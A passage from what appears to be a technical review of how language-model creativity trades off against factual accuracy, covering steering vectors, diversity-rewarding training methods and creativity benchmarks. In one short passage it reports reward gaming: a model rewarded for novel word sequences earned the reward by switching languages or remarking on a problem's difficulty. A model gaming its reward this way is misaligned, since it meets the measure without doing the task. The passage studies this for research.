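From one extreme of steering to the other, accuracy falls as surprise rises, but the changes are far from proportional. At the strongest setting, Qwen lost a quarter of its correct answers, while its stories became only 5% more surprising. At +1.5, both models were less accurate and less surprising than with no steering.

Steering a model with any large vector might disrupt it, and Glazer and colleagues report no test with a random vector of the same size. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from general disruption. But steering away from creativity raised accuracy by 4 points in Llama and 5 in Qwen, and disruption is unlikely to explain those gains.

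The surprise score rewards distance between sentences whether or not they belong together, so a text that jumps from a lighthouse to tax law to penguins would score well without being a good story. The score does correlate with experts' judgements of creativity, though. On other tests, the vector raised Llama's score for thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects from 19.3 to 28.6. When the task was to list words as unrelated as possible, Qwen's score rose from 68.1 to 73.7 and Llama's hardly changed.

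The researchers also used 500 trivia questions to compute a *hallucination direction*, subtracting the average internal state for correct answers from the average for wrong ones. Its cosine similarity with the creativity direction was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, on a scale where 1 means identical directions, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite. This is a large overlap, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would almost certainly score close to 0.

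As a check, Glazer and colleagues made a third direction from positive and negative film reviews, which should have little to do with creativity or hallucination. In Llama it scored −0.07 against creativity and −0.13 against hallucination, as hoped. In Qwen it scored −0.46 and −0.39. They describe the scores as "near zero or negative", but −0.46 means that creativity overlaps considerably with the direction of *negative* reviews. Seemingly unrelated properties can evidently overlap in Qwen, so the evidence from Llama is easier to interpret.

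The creativity and hallucination directions overlap, but much of the creativity direction is separate. If we remove the part that lies along the hallucination direction, the remainder has √(1 − 0.74²), or 67%, of the original length in Qwen and 72% in Llama. Steering with only this remainder might make stories more surprising with less loss of accuracy, but Glazer and colleagues don't report trying it.

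The overlap may arise because the creative prompt includes an instruction to avoid the obvious plot, so the vector may partly represent avoiding the obvious in general. That is what the user wants in a story, but when the obvious answer to a quiz question is right, avoiding it produces a less predictable answer that is also less likely to be true.

### Checking facts can make answers more varied

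If a single factor controlled both creativity and hallucination, every method that reduced hallucination would also reduce creativity. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested three such methods on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, expecting roughly this result.

With *Chain of Verification*, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft. *Decoding by Contrasting Layers* (DoLa) compares the last layer's predictions with an earlier layer's and favours tokens that became more likely between the two. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

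The researchers used CS4 and NeoCoder, a set of 199 programming problems. On CS4, they measured variety by how rarely a story repeats sequences of words. On NeoCoder, they measured the share of programming techniques in a model's solution that appear in none of about 30 human solutions. They call this kind of variety *divergent creativity*, and they call solving the problem correctly within the constraints *convergent creativity*.

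Chain of Verification increased divergent creativity in most models. On the programming problems, the gain reached 12.5% for the smallest Llama model and was 2% to 4% for Llama 8B and a Qwen model. On stories, it was about 5% to 8% for two Llama models and 2% for Mistral 7B. DoLa usually reduced divergent creativity, by up to 2.5% on programs and 2% to 8% on stories. Retrieval, which the researchers tested only on programs, made little consistent difference, perhaps because the documents it found didn't match the problems well.

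These results are evidence against a single trade-off between originality and accuracy, because two methods designed to reduce hallucination moved creativity in opposite directions. However, Banerjee and colleagues measured creativity but not hallucination, and relied on earlier work for the claim that each method makes models more factual. The changes in creativity were also mostly small. A broken program can count as divergent if its techniques are unusual, but convergent scores barely changed, so the extra variety doesn't seem to have meant fewer working programs.

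The researchers suspect that questioning a draft makes a model consider alternatives it would otherwise miss, though they didn't test this. They have a more specific explanation for DoLa, which works by subtracting an early layer's predictions. Activity in the early layers best predicted whether a solution would be creative. When they instead amplified the five layers most closely linked to creativity and suppressed the five least linked, divergent creativity rose in a Llama model and a Qwen model, and convergent creativity didn't fall.

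The examples Glazer and colleagues give of creativity-linked components are in layers 10 to 17, near the middle of both models. The two studies used different models and measures, but the mismatch suggests that "creativity" isn't a single thing inside a model. The parts that produce a surprising story may differ from those that produce an unusual program, and may interfere with factual accuracy to a different extent.

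### The claim that the trade-off is unavoidable

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, go further and call creativity and factual accuracy "fundamentally at odds". They write *A* for a model's accuracy, *C* for its creativity, α for the weight of creativity and κ for the model's total capacity, and propose that

*A* + α*C* = κ

If κ is fixed, *A* must decrease whenever *C* increases. Mohsin and colleagues assume the total is fixed. They present this as a natural framework and don't derive it from how models work, so their equation doesn't prove that a trade-off exists.

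The total probably also differs between models. *CREATE* (2026) tests how creatively models link concepts through chains of factual statements. When every valid chain counted, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, followed by GPT-5.5, with the open model gpt-oss-120b close behind. When only entirely factual chains counted, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were still the best, but the open models' scores dropped much further. All the scores had to fall, since a stricter filter can only remove chains, but the strongest models gave up much less creativity when accuracy mattered. The small models in the Glazer study may therefore be a poor guide to current ones.

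Mohsin and colleagues also argue that a model must go beyond its training data to improvise, and that fabrication begins when it does. But a sentence can be both new and true. For example, "Canberra" has half as many letters as "Equatorial Guinea", a fact that probably few people have ever written down.

Mohsin and colleagues' best argument is that a fixed temperature can't distinguish uncertainty caused by missing knowledge from uncertainty caused by having many good continuations. This is a sound argument against using one setting for everything. They also recommend low temperatures and fact-checking for precise work and high temperatures for creative work, which assumes that a system can treat the two kinds of work differently.

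The same paper proves that any model must give wrong answers to some possible questions, but the proof does not involve creativity and applies even to a model that never writes a story.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove a more relevant result in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. In their setting, a model sees examples of valid text and has to produce new valid text. It has *consistency* if it eventually stops producing invalid text, and *breadth* if it can eventually produce every valid text it hasn't seen. They prove that for most collections of possible languages, a large class of models can't achieve both from valid examples alone.

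A number puzzle shows why it is hard to give a wide range of answers without errors. Someone who sees 4, 8 and 16 can't tell whether the rule is "multiples of four" or "powers of two". If they give only powers of two, they may miss valid numbers, but if they include 12, they may be wrong. With only two possible rules, more examples would eventually show which is right, but for many large collections of rules, no number of valid examples is guaranteed to be enough.

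A single *invalid* example can settle the puzzle. If someone says that 12 is wrong, the rule can't be "multiples of four". Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a model can achieve both consistency and breadth for any countable collection of languages if it also sees invalid examples, and they suggest that feedback in post-training could provide such examples. But *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) shows that in a stricter version of the problem, where the model must achieve breadth soon enough, it can make hallucination rare but can't eliminate it.

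These theorems concern models that must cover *everything* valid. An assistant helping a novelist doesn't have to, because it only needs to find a good idea that others would miss. Nor does one answering factual questions, because it can leave out whatever it isn't sure of.

### One mechanism, two kinds of request

Even if a single setting always raised creativity and error together, and the same components were responsible for both, a model could still write original stories and answer factual questions accurately. Suppose a model has a careful state and an adventurous one, with these invented scores. In the careful state, it answers 90% of factual questions correctly and its stories score 2 out of 5 for originality. In the adventurous state, it answers 70% correctly and its stories score 4. A developer has to give up accuracy or originality only if the model must use the same state for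 all requests.

If the model is careful with questions and adventurous with stories, it gets 90% of the facts right and scores 4 for originality. If it misreads 5% of each kind of request, accuracy falls only to 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 70% = 89%, and originality falls to 3.9. The trade-off between originality and accuracy within each state is as steep as before, but the model doesn't have to use the same state for both questions and stories.

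Glazer and colleagues call the trade-off structural, and their experiments show more than a correlation. But they disabled components and added vectors regardless of the kind of request, so they couldn't tell whether a model can use the same parts differently for different requests. They acknowledge this possibility and suggest separating creative and factual work by framing the request, routing it to different parts of the model or changing the training objective.

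Their method shows that some separation already exists. They found the creativity direction by comparing a model's internal states under a creative prompt and a plain one, which was possible only because the prompt changes the state. But the separation seems incomplete. The models were apparently still a little too adventurous on factual questions, since pushing them further from creativity improved their trivia scores.

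Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, offer more direct evidence that a model can adjust to the request. A model can make fewer mistakes by saying only what it is sure of, but it then gives less information. The researchers let users state how factual an answer must be and trained models on artificial examples of such requests. The training made the models significantly better at meeting the stated requirement while keeping their answers informative. The models learned to balance accuracy against informativeness differently for each request. Balancing accuracy against originality is the same kind of problem, although originality is not the same as informativeness.

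Requests that mix fact and invention, such as one for a historical novel, are harder because the model would have to switch states as it writes rather than choose one for the whole request. None of these experiments tested such switching.

Training for originality could also make a model less accurate on factual questions, even though a model can in principle be original on creative requests and accurate on factual ones. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), which trained models to make creative associations, found that diversity can reduce precision, and it warns against using those models for medical advice or legal reasoning. A developer who rewards unusual answers without also rewarding accuracy on factual questions has no reason to expect the model to limit unusual answers to creative requests, so some researchers give each kind of request its own training signal.

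## Training a model to depart from the typical only when asked

Training can make a model write varied stories without a special prompt. Researchers have several methods for this, but most encourage unusual answers on every training prompt, and their inventors tested them mainly on creative tasks. It is harder to train *selective departure*, which means giving atypical answers where the request calls for them and ordinary, reliable answers elsewhere.

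### Choosing unusual winners

DPO learns from pairs of answers, a winner *w* and a loser *l*. For each pair it computes a margin

*m* = β log [*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)] − β log [*p*(*l*) / *q*(*l*)]

where *p* is the model in training and *q* is the reference model. The loss is −log σ(*m*), where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. To reduce the loss, training makes winners more likely relative to losers than they were in the reference model.

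The winner is normally the answer with the highest score. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the loss and change how they pick the pair:

1. The model writes a set of answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers whose scores fall in the top ρ percent of the score range go into one pool, and answers in the bottom ρ percent go into another.
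3. The most unusual answer in the top pool becomes the winner, and the most ordinary answer in the bottom pool becomes the loser.

Suppose the scores for café names run from 2 to 10 and ρ is 25%. Any name that scores at least 8 can then be chosen. If the top-scoring name appears in half the samples and a name scoring 8.5 appears once, the rarer name is chosen. With ρ at 0, the method is ordinary DPO. An answer can count as unusual because the model gives it a low probability, because its words are rare in the pool, or because another model rates it as unusual.

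In one test, Llama 3.1 8B invented 10,000 people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. On average, 24.1% of the values in its valid answers were distinct. DPO with fresh answers at each training step cut this to 8.5%, while the new method with fresh answers raised it to 54.1%, at almost the same quality score. (The abstract's "45.6% more diverse" is the gap in percentage points. The new method's output was more than six times as diverse.)

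The gains were smaller for stories. When the task was to list five words for a story with a given title, the method with ρ at 30% produced lists that were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's and scored 6.4% lower on quality. When an untrained Llama turned those words into one-paragraph stories, the stories contained 15% more distinct words than those written from DPO's lists and scored 2% lower. Raising ρ to 50% increased diversity further but lowered quality below the original model's.

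This method could backfire on factual questions. If a reward model fails to detect that a rare answer is false, the method may place that answer in the top pool and then select it because it is rare.

### Giving unusual examples more weight

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, keep all the pairs and multiply each pair's loss by the winner's *deviation*, δ:

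loss = −δ log σ(*m*)

Deviation is the average distance, in meaning or style, between one answer and the others to the same prompt. Chung and colleagues rescale it so that the smallest value for each prompt is 0 and the values add up to the number of answers. For example, if four stories have raw distances of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, subtracting 0.2 and multiplying by 10 gives weights of 0, 0, 1 and 3. A winning story with a weight of 3 counts three times as much in training as one with a weight of 1.

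They trained on stories from a Reddit forum where many people answer the same writing prompt, and used readers' upvotes to measure quality. Their best model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, came close to the diversity of the human stories, with quality scores only slightly below GPT-4o's. Five of the authors compared sets of four summarised stories without knowing which model had written them. They judged the new model's set more diverse than GPT-4o's every time, and said it contained the best story in 68% of comparisons, against 24% for GPT-4o. When they compared the new model with one trained using ordinary DPO, they preferred the new model on diversity by 62% to 26%, but its lead on quality (50% to 34%) could be due to chance.

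The rescaling gives zero weight to the two most ordinary stories in the example, however good they are. Quality fell when each prompt had at most four stories, because zero weights were then more common. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored the quality but lost some of the added variety.

### Putting variety into the reward

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to a prompt and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, change the score. Their method, DARLING, uses

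reward = quality × diversity

where an answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning, as judged by a classifier trained on human labels.

Suppose a model writes four programming jokes, each with a quality of 0.9, and two use the same pun on "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the other three, so it scores 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. The other two score 0.9 each. The average is 0.75, so training makes the bug jokes less likely and the others more likely. If only quality counted, all four would score the same and training wouldn't make any of them more or less likely.

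Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 real chat prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to a standard one on general requests, the model's creative-writing rating on a chess-style scale, and how many meaningfully different answers it gave per prompt.

| Model and training | Win rate | Creative writing | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no further training | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
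| Llama 8B, quality only | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| Llama 8B, DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B, no further training | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| Llama 70B, quality only | 73.3% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| Llama 70B, DARLING | 80.4% | 1531 | 4.26 |

DARLING also helped with competition mathematics. Compared with quality-only training, the chance that a single answer was right rose by 3.5 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. The chance that at least one of 128 answers was right rose by 7.6 and 10.2 points. A wrong answer in these tests has a quality of exactly 0, so novelty can't raise its score. But on questions about names and dates, a reward model that judges by reading an answer may give a false one a good score.

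In one example that hints at this risk, a user wants a single suggestion for where to buy a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The original 70B model says "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING, the model suggests Fossil, Bellroy and Coach, but it adds the reasoning anyway, including claims about a three-year warranty and card-blocking linings that neither half of the reward verifies. On hard general prompts, the 8B model's win rate was also slightly lower with DARLING (31.1%) than with training for quality alone (33.9%), though the margins of error overlap.

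When two of four answers are identical, DARLING gives each of them a diversity of 2/3, whether or not the other two are also identical to each other. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) instead uses determinantal point processes, which score the whole set at once. For two answers with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*², which is 0.99 when *s* is 0.1 and 0 when the answers are identical. Any exact repeat in a larger set also makes the determinant 0.

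### Separating two parts of the penalty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, change the training objective itself. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes, they split the KL penalty into an entropy term and a cross-entropy term. Entropy measures how spread out the model's answers are, and cross-entropy measures how unlikely they are under the reference model. With separate weights *h* and *c*, the objective can be written as

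*J* = Σ *p*(*y*) *r*(*y*) + *h* *H*(*p*) + *c* Σ *p*(*y*) log *q*(*y*)

and the best distribution is

*p*(*y*) ∝ *q*(*y*)^(*c*/*h*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/*h*)

If both weights equal β, this is the ordinary optimum. Increasing *h* while keeping *c* at β raises every probability in the ordinary optimum to the power β/*h*, then rescales them so that they sum to 1. In the earlier café example, raters' taste for the familiar cubed the odds, so setting *h* to 3β takes the cube root and restores the original probabilities.

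But the formula applies in the same way to every prompt. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a right or a wrong answer, the right one earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, and β is 0.1. A model trained to the ordinary optimum would give the wrong answer about once in 22,000 tries. With *h* at 0.3, it would do so about once in 29. Raising *h* works like raising the temperature over whole answers, so a developer who wants the model to depart from the typical only when asked would have to use a different *h* for different kinds of request.

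### Learning the right amount of variety

A model's answers can be too varied. Skobelev and colleagues measured diversity by the chance that two answers to a prompt match. They divided the model's chance by the same chance for answers from the people or programs it should imitate. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little (mode collapse), and a ratio below 1 means they vary too much (*over-dispersion*). On programming problems, their four models started with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, so the same remedy would have been wrong for some of them.

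They explain why errors can go either way. If *C* is the target's chance of a match, the expected ratio is

1 + (*V* + *B* + 2*A*) / *C*

*V* is the variation between models trained on separate samples of the data. *B* is the squared size of their average error. Neither can be negative, so both can only increase repetition. *A* measures whether the error adds probability to answers that are already common in the target, and it can be negative. For example, if the target probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, *C* is 0.38. For a model that gives each answer a third of the time, whatever sample it is trained on, *V* is 0, *B* is 0.047 and 2*A* is −0.093, so the ratio is 0.88 and the model is over-dispersed. Skobelev and colleagues trained small models on artificial languages with known probabilities and found errors in both directions.

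A model that imitates its examples well will copy a narrow spread of answers where the examples agree and a wide one where they differ. To make a model depart from the typical only where that is wanted, a developer could supply one consistent answer to each factual question and many good answers to each creative request. If all the examples for a question agree and the model's KL divergence from them is 0.01, the bound guarantees that two of the model's answers will match at least 90% of the time. The bound doesn't guarantee that the examples are right. The experiments covered surveys and code separately, not a mixture of facts and stories.

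Models can also learn to randomise on request. In one experiment, researchers trained 12 open models to produce a single number from a stated probability distribution. One version of the training gave each model the exact target probability of every next token, and the other had it imitate numbers drawn from the distribution. Both versions helped with kinds of distribution that the models hadn't seen, and the skill carried over to words. When asked for a random weekday, Qwen3 14B put about 80% of its probability on Wednesday before training and roughly 40% after. For a Gemma model, the combined share of its four most common cities fell from 74% to 15% or 24%, depending on the version.

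This training teaches models to control how much their answers vary, because they must give nearly the same number every time when the distribution is narrow. The models got worse at school-level maths problems after the training, though they predicted ordinary text about as well as before.

### A separate signal for each kind of request

Jain and colleagues tried to make DARLING selective about when it rewards diversity. They replaced its general classifier with GPT-4o, which judged whether two answers differed in the way that matters for that kind of request. For questions with one right answer, they instead multiplied quality by (1 − diversity), so that answers that agreed with each other scored higher. The table shows how many of five answers from Llama 3.1 8B were meaningfully different after training on real chat prompts.

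| Training | One right answer | Encyclopedia question | Creative writing | Advice or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Quality only | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| DARLING | 4.3 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| DARLING, judged by kind of request | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.3 |

The new judge clearly increased variety where users want it. Jain and colleagues also write that their change lets training suppress variety where one answer is right, but the results support this only weakly. All three kinds of training made the model far less consistent on such questions, and the reversed signal barely reduced this effect. The signal helped more in a run with better-balanced prompts and a temperature of 0.1, where the model trained with it gave 1.9 different answers, compared with 3.2 after quality-only training and 1.1 for the untrained model.

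Two things may explain this result. More than half of the chat prompts asked for creative writing, so the reversed signal rarely applied. The model also answered only about 3% of the test questions correctly before the extra training, so it mostly had no right answer to settle on.

The reward may even have encouraged disagreement on many factual questions. The reward model can give negative scores, and the untrained Llama's answers to these questions averaged about −0.95. If the scores entered the formula unchanged, an answer that scored −1 and agreed with all the others would have stayed at −1 after multiplying by (1 − 0). An answer with the same score that disagreed with all the others would have risen to 0 after multiplying by (1 − 1). Putting quality on a scale that starts at 0 before multiplying would avoid this problem.

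*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) trains a model to insert a marker that opens a creative passage and makes the text that follows more like a base model's. People rated the results as more creative than the ordinary post-trained model's in 70.3% of cases. The trained model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning on mathematics, improving the score on one test by about five percentage points. Because the marker is visible, a developer can count how often it appears in answers to factual questions. It could also help with mixed requests, such as a historical novel, if the model learns to open creative passages only for the parts it may invent.

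### A selective objective

The following reward combines these ideas. It is an illustration, not a published method:

reward = *Q* × (1 + *k* × *g* × *N*)

*Q* is quality, which includes accuracy, and *N* is novelty. Both range from 0 to 1. Novelty could be the share of the model's other answers that differ from this one in a way that matters for the request. The *gate*, *g*, is near 0 when a question has one right answer and near 1 when the request is open-ended. The weight *k* sets the largest possible bonus.

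This table applies the formula with *k* set to 1 and invented scores. The gate is 0.02 for the capital of Australia and 1 for a metaphor about time. The quality score for Sydney is deliberately too high, as it might be with an inaccurate reward model. The last column shows the result of adding the bonus to quality instead of multiplying quality by it.

| Answer | *Q* | *N* | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
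| Canberra | 1.00 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sydney | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Time is a river | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Time is a glacier | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.35 | 1.55 |
| A string of random words | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.05 |

On the factual question, novelty hardly matters and Canberra easily scores highest. On the creative request, the glacier outscores the river, which is slightly better but far more common. Addition would let the random words outscore the river too, because they could earn the full novelty bonus with almost no quality. Multiplication prevents this because an answer cannot score highest if its quality is below 1/(1 + *kg*) of the best answer's. That threshold is half for the metaphor and 98% for the capital.

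The published evidence for multiplying is weaker than this example suggests. When Li and colleagues compared the two approaches, multiplying did slightly better on general requests (55.2% against 53.2%) and about the same on creative writing. They had first put both scores on a common scale, though they argue for multiplying partly because it doesn't need this step.

The "1 +" in the selective version also lets an answer keep its full quality score even if every other answer matches it. Under DARLING's formula, suppose seven of eight answers are Canberra and one is Sydney. Each Canberra differs from only one of the other seven answers, so even with a quality score of 1 it scores 1 × 1/7, or about 0.14. Sydney differs from all seven, so it would score higher than Canberra with a quality score of just 0.2.

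Suppose the gate is wrongly set to 1 for the question about Australia, as if it were an open request. Canberra gets a reward of 1 × 1.1 = 1.10 and Sydney gets 0.6 × 1.9 = 1.14, so training favours the false answer. The mistake would do no harm if Sydney's quality score were correctly 0 instead of 0.6. A wrong gate is therefore most dangerous for obscure facts, where the quality score is also likely to be wrong. If the gate is instead wrongly set to 0.02 for the metaphor, the river wins by 0.80 to 0.76, and the user only gets a cliché.

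Reducing the weight *k* to 0.5 gives some protection when the gate is wrongly open, because Canberra still scores higher, at 1.05 to 0.87. The glacier still scores higher than the river, at 1.05 to 0.84.

Some requests need a separate gate for each aspect of the answer. Jain and colleagues give the example of rephrasing "The government should do more" in a few words, where the model can vary the wording but must keep the meaning. If *N* counted differences in meaning, the model would learn to change what the user said.

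### Gamed measures, new clichés and leaks

A model may learn to score well on a measure of novelty without becoming more original. Li and colleagues rewarded answers for containing four-word sequences that appeared in none of the other answers. On mathematics problems, the model earned the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was, and it was slightly less accurate than a model trained only for quality.

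Measures of meaning can miss things as well. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that the emotional arcs and opening types of stories still collapse in models trained to preserve diversity. For example, ten stories with different plots could all open with the weather and end in quiet acceptance.

Too much weight on novelty can also make answers stray from the request. Chung and colleagues used the writing prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now", in which the king could be metaphorical. GPT-4o wrote four stories about new rulers who doubt themselves. The model trained on unusual stories wrote about a bear prince, which fits the prompt, and about a couple sheltering from a storm. The summary of the storm story mentions no ruler, literal or metaphorical. A quality score therefore has to measure whether an answer still does what the user asked.

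Measuring novelty as distance from a fixed list of clichés is likely to produce new clichés. A model rewarded for not comparing time to a river could compare it to a glacier in every answer and be rewarded each time. Comparing each answer with the model's *current* answers avoids this, because the glacier's novelty falls to 0 once every answer uses it. That may be why Lanchantin and colleagues got more varied people when they generated fresh answers throughout training (54.1% distinct values) than when they used a fixed set (45.0%). But comparing answers to the same prompt doesn't reveal habits that span prompts, such as giving the hero of every story the same name.

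The most serious failure is for the model to start favoring unusual answers to factual questions. The gate exists only during training, so afterwards the model has to infer from the user's words alone whether novelty is welcome. Dierking and colleagues trained one-sided preferences into models, and those preferences spread to new subjects, so a preference for unusual answers could spread too.

### Keeping the change where it belongs

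Developers can mix factual and creative prompts in every training batch, so that training regularly rewards consistency. The factual prompts need a quality score based on a known answer or a reliable source, because rewarding agreement alone may only teach the model to repeat one mistake. The score should also give some credit for answering "I don't know" when the model can't answer correctly.

A balanced mix of prompts may make creative writing somewhat less varied. Jain and colleagues' selective training produced 3.8 different pieces of creative writing out of five with their more balanced set of prompts, compared with 4.4 with the real chat prompts. The two sets also differed in other ways, so balance may not explain the whole gap.

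Paired prompts could teach the distinction more directly. One prompt asks "Why do cats purr?" and its partner asks for a folk tale about why cats purr. The subject and most of the words are the same, so the model has to decide whether to invent based on what the user wants. Some pairs should include misleading cues, such as "Be creative and tell me when this church was built", where only the style may be inventive. Neither Li and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues trained on pairs like these, so the benefit is still a guess.

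A stronger KL penalty on factual prompts than on story prompts would add another safeguard, keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour on facts while letting it change more on stories. The penalty also preserves the earlier model's mistakes, so it should not replace a check on accuracy.

Finally, developers should run a factual regression test by asking the model the same questions before training and at regular points during it. The questions should be absent from the training data and include obscure facts, where a flawed quality score does the most damage. Overall accuracy can stay level while a model loses some facts and gains others, so developers should also check which answers are newly wrong. If new errors become more common as the stories improve, developers can return to an earlier version of the model and lower *k* or correct the gate before continuing.

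## Testing for originality and reliability together

If a developer tests a model's stories and its facts with separate sets of prompts, the model can score well on both and still perform badly in ordinary use. Creativity tests mostly use obviously creative requests, such as "Write a poem about the sea", and factual tests mostly use short quiz questions. A model could learn to be inventive with the first kind of wording and factual with the second. Neither test would reveal that it makes up a date when someone asks a history question halfway through a story, or that it writes an encyclopedia entry when someone wants a myth about a real place.

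Averaging variety over all requests can hide the same mistake, because GPT-4o's contradictory answers to quiz questions would raise its creativity score.

### Measuring how different the answers are

The simplest measure of variety is how many words two answers share, but it can miss both a new idea and a repeated one. "Time is a river that carries us away" and "Time is a thief that carries us away" differ in one word out of eight but offer different metaphors. "The hours flow past like a stream" shares only one word with the first sentence but repeats its idea.

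The distance between text embeddings works better for paraphrases. But "The treaty was signed in 1848" and "The treaty was signed in 1884" will probably have similar embeddings because they are about the same thing, even though someone who needs the date cares only about the difference.

NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended prompts published in 2025, instead counts meaningfully different answers. A small trained classifier decides whether two answers are different enough for a user to care, and a repeat earns nothing. Later answers also count for less, because users lose patience. Suppose each answer counts 0.8 times as much as the one before, and a model gives three jokes with quality scores of 8, 8 and 6 out of 10, the second of which repeats the first. The model scores

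(8 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.64 × 6) / (1 + 0.8 + 0.64) ≈ 4.9

If the third joke were also a repeat, the score would be 3.3.

Jain and colleagues also compared these measures with their labellers' majority judgments of which responses were meaningfully different. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judges in the last row are three language models told which differences matter for each kind of request.

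| Measure | All requests | One right answer | Several right answers | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Embedding distance | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Model judges with guidance | 0.90–0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67–0.87 |

The results for each kind of request come from only 15 pairs of responses, so they are rough. On creative writing, embedding distance beat two of the three guided judges. The NoveltyBench classifier did worst on questions with several right answers, such as naming a Spanish-speaking country, even though NoveltyBench includes prompts of this kind. NoveltyBench also has no questions with a single right answer, so a model that varied everything, including facts, would lose no points.

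Human raters notice differences that software misses, but each rater usually sees only a few answers, so they can miss a plot the model keeps repeating. Raters also tend to prefer familiar text.

Model judges are cheaper but also seem to favor familiar text, as GPT-4 did in the ratings that Zhang and colleagues examined. Suppose a judge picks the more familiar of two equally good stories 58% of the time. A model that writes only familiar stories would then win 58% of comparisons with an equally good but more original one, and a developer who trusted the judge would release the less original model.

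Developers can check for this bias by giving the judge pairs of stories that experienced readers consider equally good, one conventional and one unusual. An unbiased judge should choose each kind about half the time. Telling a biased judge to reward surprise may lead it to reward nonsense.

### CREATE: associations that have to be true

Truth doesn't matter in most creativity tests, but Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) designed CREATE to test creativity with answers that can be true or false. Each of its 931 questions asks for as many ways as possible to connect two things, such as the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar and any member of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. A model answers with chains of links. One of GPT-5's chains was that Abdul-Jabbar studied at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), UCLA employs the mathematician Terence Tao, and Tao is a member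 of the Academy.

A chain's quality depends on its least specific link. A language model estimates how many people or things could take part in each link. The link scores 5 if that number is at most 10, 4 if it is below 100, 3 if below 500, 2 if below 5,000 and 1 otherwise. The link between Abdul-Jabbar and UCLA is weak because many people have studied there. A chain with any false link scores 0.

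Variety comes from embedding distance, adjusted so that near-paraphrases earn almost nothing and clearly different chains earn full credit. The total score is

*s* = Σ γ^(*i* − 1) × *f*ᵢ × *d*ᵢ

where *f*ᵢ is the quality of the *i*th chain, *d*ᵢ is its adjusted distance from the most similar chain already counted, and γ is the user's patience. A program counts the chains in whichever order adds the most at each step. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a model gives three true chains with qualities of 4, 3 and 3. The second is completely different from the first, and the third resembles one of them, with an adjusted distance of 0.24. The score is 4 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 × 0.24, or about 7.3. A third chain as distinct as the second would have brought it to 9.1.

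The adjustment matters because models can produce long lists with little variety. GPT-5 gave 19 chains for Abdul-Jabbar, but 13 ran through UCLA and the other six through the Presidential Medal of Freedom.

Wadhwa and colleagues also calculated scores without requiring any links to be true, then gradually raised the required share of true links. The table compares the two extremes, with γ at 0.9, for five models from 2025 and early 2026.

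| Model | Every chain counts | Only fully true chains count | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.3 | 13.4 | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.7 | 10.4 | 44% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.9 | 9.1 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.9 | 8.7 | 37% |

Claude Opus 4.7 appears less creative than gpt-oss-120b when scores ignore whether links are true, but more creative when they take truth into account. Scores fell most steeply when the required share of true links rose from 0.5 to 0.7. Many chains have only two or three links, and a three-link chain with one false link passes at 0.5 but fails at 0.7.

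The strict scores are probably too low for unusual answers, even though the test is meant to reward little-known connections. One of the researchers checked 346 links by searching the web and compared the results with those of the model used to judge whether links were true. The model rejected 94% of the false links but also 23% of the true ones, often because they involved obscure people. For example, it rejected a link to the musician Rick McPhail as made up because it found no record of him. If such errors are independent, a chain of three true links has a 46% chance (0.77³) of being accepted.

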